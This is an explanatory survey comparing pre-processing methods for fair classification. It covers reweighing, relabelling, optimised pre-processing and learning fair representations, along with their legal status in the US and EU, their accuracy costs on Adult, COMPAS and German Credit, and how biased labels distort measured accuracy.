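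Guessing people's groups is especially risky for data correction when the guesses come from the same attributes that the classifier uses. Suppose the employer never recorded sex and guesses it from degrees, listing all 42 degree holders as men and the other 58 applicants as women. These guesses are right for 68 of the 100 applicants. Reweighing then gives both guessed groups a hiring rate of 0.4, but the weighted rates are still 0.56 for actual men and 0.23 for actual women, so the true gap has fallen only from 0.40 to 0.33. The correction has also removed the link between degrees and hiring, which was useful information.

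*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that predictions can be independent of the most probable guess of each person's group and still depend on the true group. In its simulations, methods that treated the guess as the truth could not remove all of the unfairness.

Other experiments are more encouraging. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (2023) guessed the missing groups in Adult, COMPAS and a dataset of law students, then used the guesses to train classifiers under fairness constraints. This made the classifiers fairer to the true groups on all three datasets. *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (2023) compared classifiers that rely on group data, tolerate errors in it or ignore it. On four real datasets, the last two kinds could perform about as well as the first, although the paper warns that they need care in practice.

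Some newer methods try to allow for errors in the guesses. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) used an image model to guess the race of people in face videos. Training directly on the guesses gave no guarantee of fairness, so its method uses the image model only to estimate how often the group labels are wrong, and trains the classifier to allow for that error rate. *Optimisation Strategies for Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) proposes changing attributes so that their distributions match across two groups, without using any individual's group.

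Most of these studies test audits or training methods, and few appear to test relabelling or optimised pre-processing directly when group labels are missing. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025), a benchmark that includes reweighing and optimised pre-processing, treats the protected attribute as part of the dataset. The successes with guessed groups are therefore only indirect evidence that correcting the data would also work with guesses. An organisation that has to guess should at least collect the true group for a sample of people and measure the gap in that sample.

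### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes in US law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which includes explicitly using a protected attribute in a decision, from disparate impact, where a rule that does not mention the attribute leads to substantially different outcomes for different groups. Using the attribute to reduce disparate impact can therefore be disparate treatment. Calmon and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers that use the attribute may qualify as disparate treatment, but they argue that the intent and effect are to reduce disparate impact.

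Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination, prohibits both. Since 1991 it has also barred employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This is a serious obstacle to using two naive Bayes in hiring, since adjusting a group's counts amounts to moving its cut-off. Optimised pre-processing is also open to legal challenge, because it changes applicants' records according to their group.

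Relabelling and reweighing are probably safer, since the final classifier can treat applicants with identical files identically. But they still use each person's group to alter past outcomes. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not discard test results because of race without strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. It is unclear whether a court would apply the same reasoning to training data.

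Federal policy has since moved against disparate-impact claims. Under an executive order of April 2025, agencies are to give them low priority, and the employment regulator's proposal to rescind its guidelines continues that policy. Neither step can repeal the disparate-impact rule that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, and workers can still sue under it themselves. But disparate-treatment claims now make up a larger share of employers' legal risk.

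Similarly, according to *Fairness Under Unawareness*, regulators may use guesses about people's groups to assess disparate impact in lending, but the guesses may not be used to make lending decisions.

### Sensitive data in EU law

European law can also forbid using a person's group in a decision, even where doing so makes predictions more accurate. Kamiran and Calders cite a 2011 European Court of Justice ruling that, from December 2012, stopped insurers from charging women less than men, despite evidence that men had more accidents.

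The EU AI Act deals with the separate question of whether an organisation may hold the data it needs to correct a bias. As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion and health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Sex and age are not special categories. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It may not give other parties access to the sensitive data, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

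Relabelling fits these conditions fairly well, because the provider can correct the training data and then delete the sensitive column. Optimised pre-processing fits them less well when the protected attribute is ethnicity, because it needs the ethnicity of every new applicant. Its standard form also keeps the ethnicity column in the changed dataset, so the provider could not share that dataset.

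The EU amended the Act in 2026. The Council gave its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Slovenian news article *Nova pravila za umetno inteligenco* reported that the changes had entered into force. The amendments delay some compliance requirements (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*). The European Commission's original proposal would also have extended the permission to use sensitive data beyond high-risk systems, so an organisation that relies on Article 10(5) should check the amended text.

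## How much accuracy do the methods cost?

If a classifier is trained to treat groups more equally, its predictions have to differ from some of the biased decisions in its training data, so its measured accuracy usually falls. Calmon and colleagues tested how far it falls after optimised pre-processing on the COMPAS and Adult datasets, using logistic regression and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

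### The 2017 experiment

In the COMPAS data, the protected attribute was race, with African-American and white defendants as the two groups. The classifiers could also use charge severity, number of prior offences and age band. In Adult, which supplied 32,561 records, the protected attribute was sex, and the only other attributes were age in decades and education in years.

The experiment used five-fold cross-validation. Each round had four steps:

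1. Find the random rule from the training records, with the tolerance ε set at 0.05 or 0.1.
2. Apply the rule to the training records and train both classifiers on the result.
3. Change the attributes of the test records, using the version of the rule for people whose labels are unknown.
4. Classify the changed test records and compare the results with the original labels.

A tolerance of 0.05 corresponds to a parity ratio of at least 0.95, and a tolerance of 0.1 to a ratio of at least 0.91. Calmon and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC and the remaining discrimination on the same scale as ε, where 0 means parity and 1 means that one group's predicted rate is twice the other's. For comparison, they trained the same classifiers on unchanged data, with and without the protected attribute, and tested an earlier method called learning fair representations.

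The paper plots the results and describes them in words. On COMPAS, leaving out race reduced discrimination with almost no effect on AUC, but much of the discrimination remained because the other attributes are related to race. Optimised pre-processing brought discrimination close to the chosen ε but lowered AUC more. On Adult, leaving out sex already reduced discrimination substantially. Optimised pre-processing reduced it further, again with some loss of AUC.

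The hiring example shows how such a loss comes about. With sex and degree as inputs, the original classifier has an AUC of about 0.75. The earlier rule that changes only labels has no utility loss. A classifier that learned the rule's new rates exactly would rank women with degrees first (0.70), then men with degrees (0.52), women without (0.30) and men without (0.22). Against the employer's original decisions, this ranking has an AUC of only 0.57, lower than the 0.65 of the classifier that ignores sex. The employer preferred men, so any ranking without that preference will match those decisions less well.

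In the 2017 experiment, Calmon and colleagues calculated discrimination from each group's average output, which affects how much a user can learn from the results. These outputs were probably probabilities, because AUC needs scores rather than yes-or-no answers. The scale of the Adult plot, which is labelled up to 1.75, also suggests this. Probabilities that matched the recorded incomes would give a value of about 1.8, whereas yes-or-no predictions on Adult usually differ between the sexes by much more. If the outputs were probabilities, the experiment shows that average probabilities came close to parity, but decisions made with a cut-off may not have.

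Every classifier also used the same few, coarse attributes, so the comparison measures only the accuracy lost to the correction itself. It excludes the accuracy an organisation would lose by discarding columns such as occupation and working hours, and by grouping ages into decades, to make the optimisation manageable.

### Learning fair representations

Richard Zemel and colleagues introduced learning fair representations in 2013. The method describes each person by their degree of membership in a small number of prototypes, which are artificial typical cases. A person's memberships depend on how close their attributes are to each prototype, and they add up to 1. Each prototype has a score for the favourable outcome, and a person's predicted probability of that outcome is the average of these scores, weighted by their memberships.

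Suppose the employer's files produce two prototypes, with scores of 0.7 and 0.2. An applicant with a membership of 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second gets a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. If men and women both have an average membership of 0.4 in the first prototype, both have an average probability of 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40, so equal average memberships guarantee equal average predictions. As with the other methods, applying a cut-off can bring back a gap between men and women, for example if men's memberships vary more than women's.

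The program chooses the prototypes and their scores by minimising a weighted sum of three quantities:

- the difference between the groups' average memberships
- the distance between people's original attributes and the attributes reconstructed from the prototypes
- the error in predicting the labels

Calmon and colleagues used the weights of 50, 0.01 and 1 that Zemel and colleagues had recommended. They wrote their own version of the program because no code was available.

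Optimised pre-processing has similar aims to learning fair representations, but its user can limit the difference between groups directly. With the older method, the user adjusts a weight and then has to check how large the difference is. The older method also handles only two groups, which is why the 2017 experiment used only two, and its distance measure ignores changes to a person's outcome.

On COMPAS, learning fair representations reduced discrimination with a smaller loss of AUC than optimised pre-processing. Calmon and colleagues suggest this is because its prototypes were unrestricted, while their method had to produce records with the original columns and stay within the distortion limit. They expect a looser limit to recover some accuracy, if the user finds the extra changes to the data acceptable.

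On Adult, learning fair representations reduced discrimination only slightly. Calmon and colleagues could lower it further by changing the weights, but AUC then fell below the range of their plot. They note that this does not contradict the good results Zemel and colleagues reported on Adult, because the earlier paper measured the difference between the groups' rates rather than their ratio. The earlier paper also used 103 yes-or-no features, while the 2017 experiment used 31.

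### Was the comparison fair?

Three NIPS reviewers of Calmon and colleagues' paper criticised its comparison of methods. One called it unfair because nobody had tuned the older method's weights, and wanted to see many more values of ε than two. Another thought it was probably fair, since neither method had been tuned, but said readers could not tell how well either would do at its best. A third objected that the paper included no in-processing or post-processing methods, so it did not show whether the extra complexity was worthwhile.

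That third reviewer also judged that learning fair representations was better than optimised pre-processing on COMPAS, with higher AUC and less discrimination. On Adult, the reviewer found the two methods hard to compare because their levels of discrimination were so different. The AUC losses from optimised pre-processing seemed large to the reviewer on both datasets, much larger than the difference between logistic regression and a random forest, so the reviewer doubted that the method was practical.

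The paper's abstract calls the same losses a "small cost". In their later note on the software, Calmon and colleagues write that discrimination fell "without major reduction in the accuracy". Both descriptions may be defensible, because there is no agreed standard for how much AUC a given reduction in discrimination is worth. But switching from logistic regression to a random forest is a common way to improve predictions, so a correction that reduces accuracy by much more than that switch improves it would matter to a bank.

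In the published version, Calmon and colleagues say that reasonable changes to the three weights made no significant difference to the results. They write that "we do not claim that our method outperforms LFR" (learning fair representations), because adjusting either method's settings would produce different balances of accuracy and discrimination. They do claim that their method gives direct control over discrimination, through ε, and over changes to people's records. The experiment supports the claim about discrimination at two values of ε. Comparing how much accuracy the methods lose would require a curve for each, showing the best AUC available at every level of discrimination.

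### An independent test on three datasets

Islam and colleagues provide a broader comparison. They tested 18 variants of 13 methods on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, and three further variants in an appendix. Five of the 13 methods were pre-processing, five in-processing and three post-processing. They took the code for reweighing and optimised pre-processing from AI Fairness 360 and trained logistic regression on the corrected data. The appendix gives these averages from five-fold cross-validation:

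| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: parity ratio | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: parity ratio | German Credit: accuracy | German Credit: parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Reweighing | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Optimised pre-processing | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

Islam and colleagues always divide the lower rate by the higher one, so the ratio does not show which group was ahead.

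Both corrections made the classifier much less accurate on Adult. Predicting a low income for everyone in this dataset would be right about 75% of the time, and the uncorrected classifier beat that by nine percentage points. The lead fell to two points with reweighing and disappeared with optimised pre-processing.

Accuracy alone gives a poor picture of what happened, however, because the two corrected classifiers made different mistakes. The first two columns of figures below come from the appendix, and the last follows from them:

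| Method | High earners correctly identified | Correct when predicting a high income | People predicted to have a high income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 56% | 72% | about 19% |
| Reweighing | 21% | 64% | about 8% |
| Optimised pre-processing | 49% | 50% | about 24% |

After reweighing, the classifier predicted a high income for only one person in twelve and missed four fifths of the high earners. After optimised pre-processing, it predicted roughly the right number of high incomes, but half of those predictions were wrong. A bank that used the first classifier to find high earners for a savings product would miss most of them. With the second, it would find about half of them but also approach as many people with lower incomes.

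The low total also affects the measure of fairness. With reweighing, the classifier predicted a high income for 8% of people, so a parity ratio of 0.79 means a gap of about two percentage points between the sexes. With optimised pre-processing, the figure was 24%, so a ratio of 0.89 means a gap of about three points. Optimised pre-processing therefore came closer to parity by the ratio but not by the gap.

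German Credit shows the opposite pattern. Reweighing led the classifier to rate about 95% of applicants as good risks, although only 70% were. When nearly everyone gets the favourable outcome, the groups' rates cannot differ much.

On COMPAS, Islam and colleagues found that optimised pre-processing reached a ratio of 0.78, further from parity than in Calmon and colleagues' own 2017 experiment. This may be because Islam and colleagues measured decisions, whereas the 2017 figures were probably averages of probabilities. The settings may also have differed.

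### Doubtful figures

Some accuracies in the appendix are inconsistent with the other columns. On German Credit, the uncorrected classifier correctly identified 86% of the good risks and was right in 77% of the cases it rated good. Since 70% of the cases in the data are good risks, its accuracy should be about 0.72, but the appendix reports 0.77. A post-processing method in the same table has almost the same two percentages and an accuracy of 0.71. If 0.72 is right, neither reweighing nor optimised pre-processing reduced accuracy on German Credit.

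The accuracy of 0.61 for reweighing on COMPAS is similarly inconsistent with the other columns, which imply about 0.66. If 0.66 is right, reweighing lowered accuracy by two points instead of seven and did better than optimised pre-processing on both accuracy and parity. But Islam and colleagues say in their main text that reweighing has a high accuracy penalty on COMPAS, so the mistake could equally be in the other columns. The ranking of the two methods on this dataset is uncertain until someone repeats the test.

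On Adult, the figures for the uncorrected classifier, reweighing and optimised pre-processing are consistent with one another, apart from rounding, but those for several other methods are not. For example, one post-processing method has a reported accuracy of 0.74, but its other figures imply about 0.80.

Reweighing also made predictions on COMPAS depend more on race, which accuracy does not measure. Islam and colleagues checked how many predictions would change if only a person's race changed. The share was 10% for the uncorrected classifier, 26% after reweighing and 2% after optimised pre-processing. After reweighing, the classifier had evidently learned to use race to offset differences in the other attributes. On Adult, almost no predictions would change after either correction. An organisation that reweighs its data and leaves the protected attribute in the classifier's inputs should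 therefore check how the classifier uses that attribute.

### Did other methods cost less?

Islam and colleagues' appendix covers additional methods, including an in-processing one by Alekh Agarwal and colleagues. It trains a series of classifiers, penalising some mistakes more heavily than others each time, and then chooses among them at random. On Adult, it reached a parity ratio of 0.90 with an accuracy of 0.80, five points higher than optimised pre-processing at nearly the same ratio. On COMPAS, it had an accuracy of 0.65 and a ratio of 0.98. Optimised pre-processing was slightly ahead only on German Credit, by one point of accuracy at the same ratio.

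A much simpler pre-processing method, the disparate impact remover, did about as well as reweighing on Adult. Michael Feldman and colleagues published it in 2015. It leaves the labels unchanged and shifts each group's attribute values until both groups have the same distribution. It reached a ratio of 0.80 with a reported accuracy of 0.79, two percentage points above reweighing's. That advantage is doubtful, because the two methods identified the same share of high earners and their predictions of high income were correct about equally often.

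Islam and colleagues found no significant difference overall in performance between pre-processing and in-processing. Post-processing methods were on average two to five points less accurate than the others with the same fairness target. The researchers tested pre-processing only with logistic regression. They say its results depend on the classifier trained afterwards, so they could not conclude that it always performs as well as in-processing.

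Like the 2017 experiment, this one compares the methods at particular settings. Islam and colleagues mostly used the values that each method's authors recommended or that came with the code. Many organisations would use the methods this way, but the results do not show the best that each can achieve.

### Why the cost differs between datasets

Accuracy fell most when the correction aimed at a kind of fairness that the uncorrected classifier was far from meeting. On Adult, uncorrected logistic regression had a parity ratio of 0.27, but its error rates for men and women differed by less than ten percentage points. In-processing methods that aimed at equal error rates therefore had little to correct, and they kept accuracies of 0.79 to 0.82. Two post-processing methods with similar aims had lower reported accuracies, 0.78 and the doubtful 0.74. Islam and colleagues attribute this to post-processing,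 which typically balances accuracy and fairness less well. Most methods that aimed at demographic parity lost more accuracy. Islam and colleagues suggest that these methods had to move the boundary between high and low predicted incomes much further.

A simple calculation supports this explanation. If the total number of favourable outcomes stays the same, the smallest share of labels that must change to reach parity is

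2 × gap × f × d,

where f and d are the favoured and disadvantaged groups' shares of the data. This is twice the number of swaps in relabelling, divided by the number of records. It comes to 20% for the employer's files, nearly 9% for Adult, about 6% for COMPAS and about 3% for German Credit. A classifier that had matched every recorded label would lose exactly that much accuracy in moving to parity.

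Real classifiers can lose less accuracy than the calculation predicts, because some of the predictions that the correction changes were already wrong. They can lose more if the correction changes predictions for people who aren't borderline cases, or disturbs what the classifier learns from the attributes. Optimised pre-processing lost nine, four and one points of accuracy on the three datasets, in the order that the calculation predicts.

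The calculation also implies that no improvement to the algorithm will let even a nearly perfect classifier reach parity on Adult, with the same total, at an accuracy above about 91%. An in-processing method by Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues is an exception to the general pattern. It kept an accuracy of 0.82 on Adult because it explicitly restricts how much accuracy may fall, but it reached a parity ratio of only 0.74.

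### What FairPrep measured

The 2025 benchmark *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* introduced FairPrep, software for comparing pre-processing methods. It applied four of them to five datasets and reported these parity ratios for three:

| Method | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.360 | 0.788 | 0.897 |
| Reweighing | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Learning fair representations | 0.601 | 0.786 | 1.000 |
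| Disparate impact remover | 0.360 | 0.788 | 0.897 |
| Optimised pre-processing | 0.816 | 0.906 | 0.927 |

These ratios describe the labels in the data before a classifier is trained. Reweighing always scores 1.000 because its weights are calculated to make the groups' rates equal. The disparate impact remover changes only attributes, so its score always matches the original data's. The table therefore doesn't support the benchmark's conclusion that this method has little effect on its own. In Islam and colleagues' tests, it raised the parity ratio of predictions on Adult from 0.27 to 0.80.

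The table gives some information about optimised pre-processing, because the method changes labels and its settings determine how much. On Adult, the label ratio of 0.816 just passes the four-fifths rule and corresponds to an ε of about 0.23, a looser limit than the 0.05 and 0.1 of the 2017 experiment. The method also kept the number of favourable labels nearly constant. The number rose from 11,687 to 12,330 in Adult and fell from 2,795 to 2,793 in COMPAS.

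Learning fair representations distorted the totals far more. It left 4,664 high earners in Adult and 161 favourable labels among 5,278 COMPAS defendants. Its German ratio was perfect only because all 1,000 applicants received a favourable label. In 2017, the same method had kept more accuracy on COMPAS than optimised pre-processing. These differences suggest that its settings matter a great deal, as the NIPS reviewers suspected.

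FairPrep can also train classifiers on the corrected data, but the paper gives those results only for reweighing, with logistic regression on Adult. The benchmark measured balanced accuracy at every cut-off from 0.01 to 0.99. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of high earners classified correctly and the share of low earners classified correctly. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer scores 0.5, even if that answer is usually right. After reweighing, balanced accuracy was similar to the original classifier's, and most fairness measures stayed closer to parity across the range of cut-offs.

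This looks much better for reweighing than Islam and colleagues' results. Their figures imply that balanced accuracy on Adult fell from about 0.74 to 0.59 after reweighing, and to 0.66 after optimised pre-processing. The most likely explanation is that the cut-off was too high for the reweighed classifier's new scores. The classifier predicted a high income for only 8% of people, and a lower cut-off would identify many more high earners. Choosing a new cut-off after training could then avoid much of the apparent loss of accuracy from reweighing on Adult. Nobody has published the same sweep for optimised pre-processing in this benchmark, so it is unclear whether that method would benefit as much.

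### Where two naive Bayes comes in

*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) includes the two naive Bayes method in an open benchmark that compares methods under many measures of fairness. Islam and colleagues say this benchmark covers variations of four methods and leaves out post-processing, so they evidently do not count two naive Bayes as post-processing.

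Friedler and colleagues found that many fairness measures correlate strongly with one another, although individual methods tend to do best on particular measures. Their results also changed noticeably with the random split of the data into training and test records. Islam and colleagues saw little variation when they repeated their tests ten times on Adult, a large dataset. If a comparison doesn't report the variation between splits, a difference of a point or two is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

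Other comparisons differ in what they include. Jones, Hickey and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms*, looked for methods with good open-source code and for a single scale on which to rank them. Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, used reweighing as a baseline in tests on eight datasets. They left out methods that edit attributes or labels, including optimised pre-processing, because they assumed that the recorded data were correct and that editing them could therefore mislead the classifier.

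No published study appears to compare the two naive Bayes method directly with optimised pre-processing. Islam and colleagues did not test the 2010 classifiers separately, because they regarded them as incorporated in other methods.

### Which indirect comparisons are legitimate?

The methods' changes in accuracy are not directly comparable across experiments because the starting models differed. Kamishima and colleagues found that two naive Bayes gained half a point on Adult, but that was over a poor uncorrected model. In Islam and colleagues' tests, optimised pre-processing lost nine points relative to a logistic regression with an accuracy of 0.84.

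Reweighing links the two lines of work, but only weakly. Kamiran and Calders compared their corrections with the 2010 classifiers on Adult, and Islam and colleagues compared reweighing with optimised pre-processing on the same dataset. The best results in the first comparison were chosen from 25 combinations of correction and classifier, whereas the second comparison used reweighing with logistic regression alone. We therefore cannot use the two comparisons together to rank the two naive Bayes method against optimised pre-processing.

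Islam and colleagues did test a closer substitute, a post-processing method that Faisal Kamiran, Asim Karim and Xiangliang Zhang published in 2012. Where a finished classifier's predictions are uncertain, the method gives every woman the favourable outcome and every man the unfavourable one. This amounts to lowering the cut-off for women and raising it for men, which modified naive Bayes also does by adjusting its counts.

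| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: parity ratio | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: parity ratio | German Credit: accuracy | German Credit: parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing borderline predictions | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Optimised pre-processing | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

Neither method is better on all three datasets. Reversing borderline predictions was slightly better on Adult and clearly worse on German Credit. On COMPAS it came closer to parity, but its reported accuracy of 0.60 is doubtful, since the other figures reported for it imply about 0.65. Reversing predictions also changed the number of favourable predictions. The other columns of the appendix imply that it predicted a high income for about 37% of people in Adult, when 25% had one, and rated only about half of the German applicants as good risks. The count-adjustment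 loop of 2010 checks this number as it runs, so it might have lost less accuracy. The comparison is therefore better evidence about moving cut-offs in general than about two naive Bayes.

A direct test would not be difficult. Optimised pre-processing works with any classifier, so a researcher could train naive Bayes on its output and compare the result with two naive Bayes, using the same records, age and education bands, and test splits. If the researcher adjusted the cut-offs so that both methods gave the favourable outcome to the same number of people, the gap and the ratio would show the same method as closer to parity. Repeating the test at several values of ε, and stopping the loop at several sizes of gap, would produce the two curves that the NIPS reviewers asked for in 2017.

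## Does lower measured accuracy mean worse decisions?

If the test labels are biased, a corrected classifier is marked wrong whenever it departs from that bias, even when its decision is right. The test data alone are usually not enough to tell whether lower measured accuracy means worse decisions, because that depends on what the labels mean and how they went wrong.

### Scoring the same decisions twice

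Suppose that ten of the 40 women whom the employer rejected were in fact qualified, six with degrees and four without, and that every other label in the files is right. Then 30 men and 20 women deserved a job. The table shows how many of the 100 decisions are correct by each standard:

| Decisions | By the recorded labels | By the true labels |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's own | 100 | 90 |
| Naive Bayes using sex (hires the 30 men with degrees) | 70 | 60 |
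| Naive Bayes trained on the relabelled files (hires all 42 degree holders) | 66 | 68 |
| A perfect classifier | 90 | 100 |

Relabelling lowered accuracy by four points when measured against the employer's files, but actual accuracy rose by eight points. A perfect classifier would score lower on those files than one that copied the employer's decisions.

The gain depends on which women the employer overlooked. If only two of the ten had degrees, both versions of naive Bayes would make 60 correct decisions. If none did, the corrected version would make 56 and really would be worse.

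### Decisions, facts and stand-ins

Lower accuracy is a real loss when the label is a fact the user wants to predict. *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (Žliobaitė, 2015) assumes labels of this kind, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. The labels in the Adult data are also facts. A woman's low income may result from discrimination, but the label still describes her income, so a bank looking for high earners is worse off if a corrected classifier misses them. Past hiring decisions and loan approvals are different because they record what someone decided, not what the applicant deserved.

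Some labels accurately record the wrong thing. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) cite a US healthcare algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their medical needs. Less money had historically been spent on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same risk score. The COMPAS labels have a similar weakness. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) point out that these labels cover only two years and rely on the assumption that every crime is caught.

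### When a constraint recovers the best classifier

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked whether training on biased data with a fairness constraint could produce the classifier that is most accurate on the true data. In their model, the best classifier accepts the same share of both groups and makes random errors at the same rate in each. The data for the advantaged group are sound, but the data for the disadvantaged group are missing some deserving people, have the wrong label for some, or both.

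Such bias can reverse a program's decisions. Suppose the best classifier would accept 90 women, of whom 60 deserve the job. If two thirds of the deserving women are missing from the training data, 20 deserving and 30 undeserving women remain. Rejecting all 50 then produces fewer errors on the training data (20) than accepting them (30).

Blum and Stangl's main remedy is equal opportunity, which requires a classifier to accept the same share of deserving people in each group. It works because the assumed bias removes or mislabels deserving women at random. Those who remain and are correctly labelled are a representative sample, so the best classifier still accepts the same share of them as of deserving men. Under this constraint, a classifier that rejected every woman would also have to reject every man, which would produce many errors if men are numerous and their labels are accurate.

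If the only bias is mislabelling, their condition for success simplifies to

1 − 2η > 2rν(1 − η),

where η is the best classifier's error rate, r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, and ν is the share of its deserving members who have the wrong label. If half the applicants are women and the employer wrongly rejected two thirds of the deserving ones, the best classifier must be wrong in fewer than a quarter of cases. If the disadvantaged group makes up at most a third of the population, an error rate below a quarter is enough for any amount of either bias or both.

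Blum and Stangl also studied a form of reweighing that gives extra weight to favourable labels in the disadvantaged group until its rate matches the other group's. This recovers the best classifier under either bias alone, but it can fail when both are present. Suppose 20 of 80 women are qualified, the same 25% as among men. Two thirds of the unqualified women are missing from the data, and half of the qualified women have the wrong label. Of the 40 women left, ten have a favourable label. The rate is still 25%, so reweighing changes nothing. The qualified women have ten favourable and ten unfavourable labels, so accepting them all would match the labels no better than rejecting them all.

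This result does not directly apply to Kamiran and Calders' reweighing, which also lowers the weight of favourable labels in the advantaged group. In Blum and Stangl's model those labels are sound, so lowering their weight could introduce new errors.

### Does demographic parity work too?

Blum and Stangl conclude that a demographic parity constraint fails under both kinds of bias. In their example, half of each group is deserving, and the attributes identify those people exactly. If half the deserving women are missing from the data, the best classifier accepts half of the men in the sample but only a third of the women, so a constraint that requires equal acceptance rates rules it out.

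Their conclusion seems too strong for mislabelling. Changing a label removes nobody from the data, so the best classifier still accepts the same share of each group and satisfies the constraint. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) derives the exact conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best classifier. When mislabelling is the only bias, those conditions reduce to the inequality above, so demographic parity recovers the best classifier in the same cases as equal opportunity.

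The two papers' results conflict when records are missing. Sharma and Deshpande's conditions imply that parity succeeds even in Blum and Stangl's example. The results probably differ because Sharma and Deshpande calculate acceptance rates over the original population, whereas Blum and Stangl use the biased sample. In practice, an employer who kept a full list of applicants, including those with no recorded outcome, could equalise rates over the whole list.

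Sharma and Deshpande also extended the equal-opportunity result to cases where some people's outcomes are harder to predict than others', and to any data if the classifier is allowed to leave uncertain cases undecided.

All of these results depend on the bias not varying with people's attributes. If an employer turns away only borderline women, as in the threshold model of Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), the deserving women who keep their favourable labels are the strongest candidates, so they no longer represent deserving women as a whole. Most of the results also require the two groups to have equal true rates, which Blum and Stangl acknowledge may be unrealistic in some settings.

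### Can the records show how biased they are?

Favier and colleagues derived a partial test. Suppose that the groups' true rates are equal, and that mislabelling depends only on a person's group and true label. For each group, the true rate must then lie between

1 − P(−) / max P(− | x) and P(+) / max P(+ | x),

where P(+) and P(−) are the group's recorded rates of favourable and unfavourable labels, and the maximum is the highest rate among people with any one set of attributes x. If the groups' ranges do not overlap, the assumptions are wrong.

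In the hiring example, the true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 90% for men and from 5% to 60% for women. These ranges overlap, so the assumptions are possible, but the shared true rate could be anything from 20% to 60%. The files fit both ends of that range equally well. If the rate is 60%, the men's labels are right and the employer wrongly rejected 20 women. If it is 20%, the women's labels are right and 20 of the 30 men hired did not deserve their jobs.

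Favier and colleagues also note that, under these assumptions, turning biased scores into fair ones never changes the order of people within a group. The conversion amounts to using a different cut-off for each group, as modified naive Bayes does. The employer cannot work out the right cut-offs from the data alone. It needs outside evidence, for instance from a second panel that assesses a random sample of rejected applicants without seeing their names or sex.

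### Tests with known true labels

Wick and colleagues generated artificial data in which they knew the true labels, then added bias. They compared an ordinary classifier with reweighing, a penalty for unequal rates during training, and their own method. They measured performance by F1, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, and repeated each test on ten datasets.

When researchers scored the classifiers on the biased labels, the fairer ones sometimes did worse than the ordinary classifier, as in most published comparisons. On the true labels, the fairer ones did better, and their lead grew as the researchers added more mislabelling. The 2010 naive Bayes methods showed the same reversal on Kamishima and colleagues' artificial data.

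Wick and colleagues repeated the test on COMPAS, treating the recorded labels as true and adding simulated bias. When they removed some records beforehand to make the groups' rates equal, fairness again improved true accuracy. When they left the recorded difference in place, fairness reduced true accuracy until the simulated bias was large enough, then improved it.

Missing records caused a different problem. The researchers made favourable labels rarer in the protected group, but only in the training data. The ordinary classifier was then unfair to the protected group, while reweighing and the training penalty overcorrected and were unfair to the other group. Both corrections were based on a sample that understated how often the protected group received favourable labels. Accuracy fell in all three cases, even when measured against the biased labels.

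Their own method avoided this by comparing the groups' rates on a large set of unlabelled records, which they assumed to be free of this bias. One reviewer considered that assumption a critical limitation and objected to the paper's reliance on synthetic data (NeurIPS, 2019). NeurIPS accepted the paper because reviewers found its ideas unusually interesting, though they were dissatisfied with the experiments.

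*ABCFair* (2024) partly addresses the objection about synthetic data. It tested several methods on a dataset of school performance that has both biased and unbiased labels. Among classifiers trained on the biased labels, fairer ones were less accurate when measured against those labels but more accurate when measured against the unbiased ones. Methods that looked best in the usual comparison did worse on the unbiased labels. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but it comes from one dataset.

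### A causal account of fair data

In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) imagine a fair world in which the protected attribute has no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through other attributes. They then alter real records to resemble that world. Their method requires the user to draw a diagram of which attributes influence which others.

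Warping, one of the two methods they test, preserves each person's rank within their group. If a black applicant has more debt than 30% of black applicants, the program replaces that debt with the amount that is higher than the debts of 30% of white applicants. It also adjusts the label and every other attribute that the protected attribute affects, and leaves the rest unchanged.

One test used 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of black applicants. A classifier trained and tested on the original records had a gap of 0.19 between the groups and an AUC of 0.716. Trained and tested on the warped records instead, it had a gap below 0.01 and an AUC of 0.713. The groups' error rates also differed by little more than a percentage point. Parity and equal error rates usually conflict, but both can hold if the groups' true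 rates are equal.

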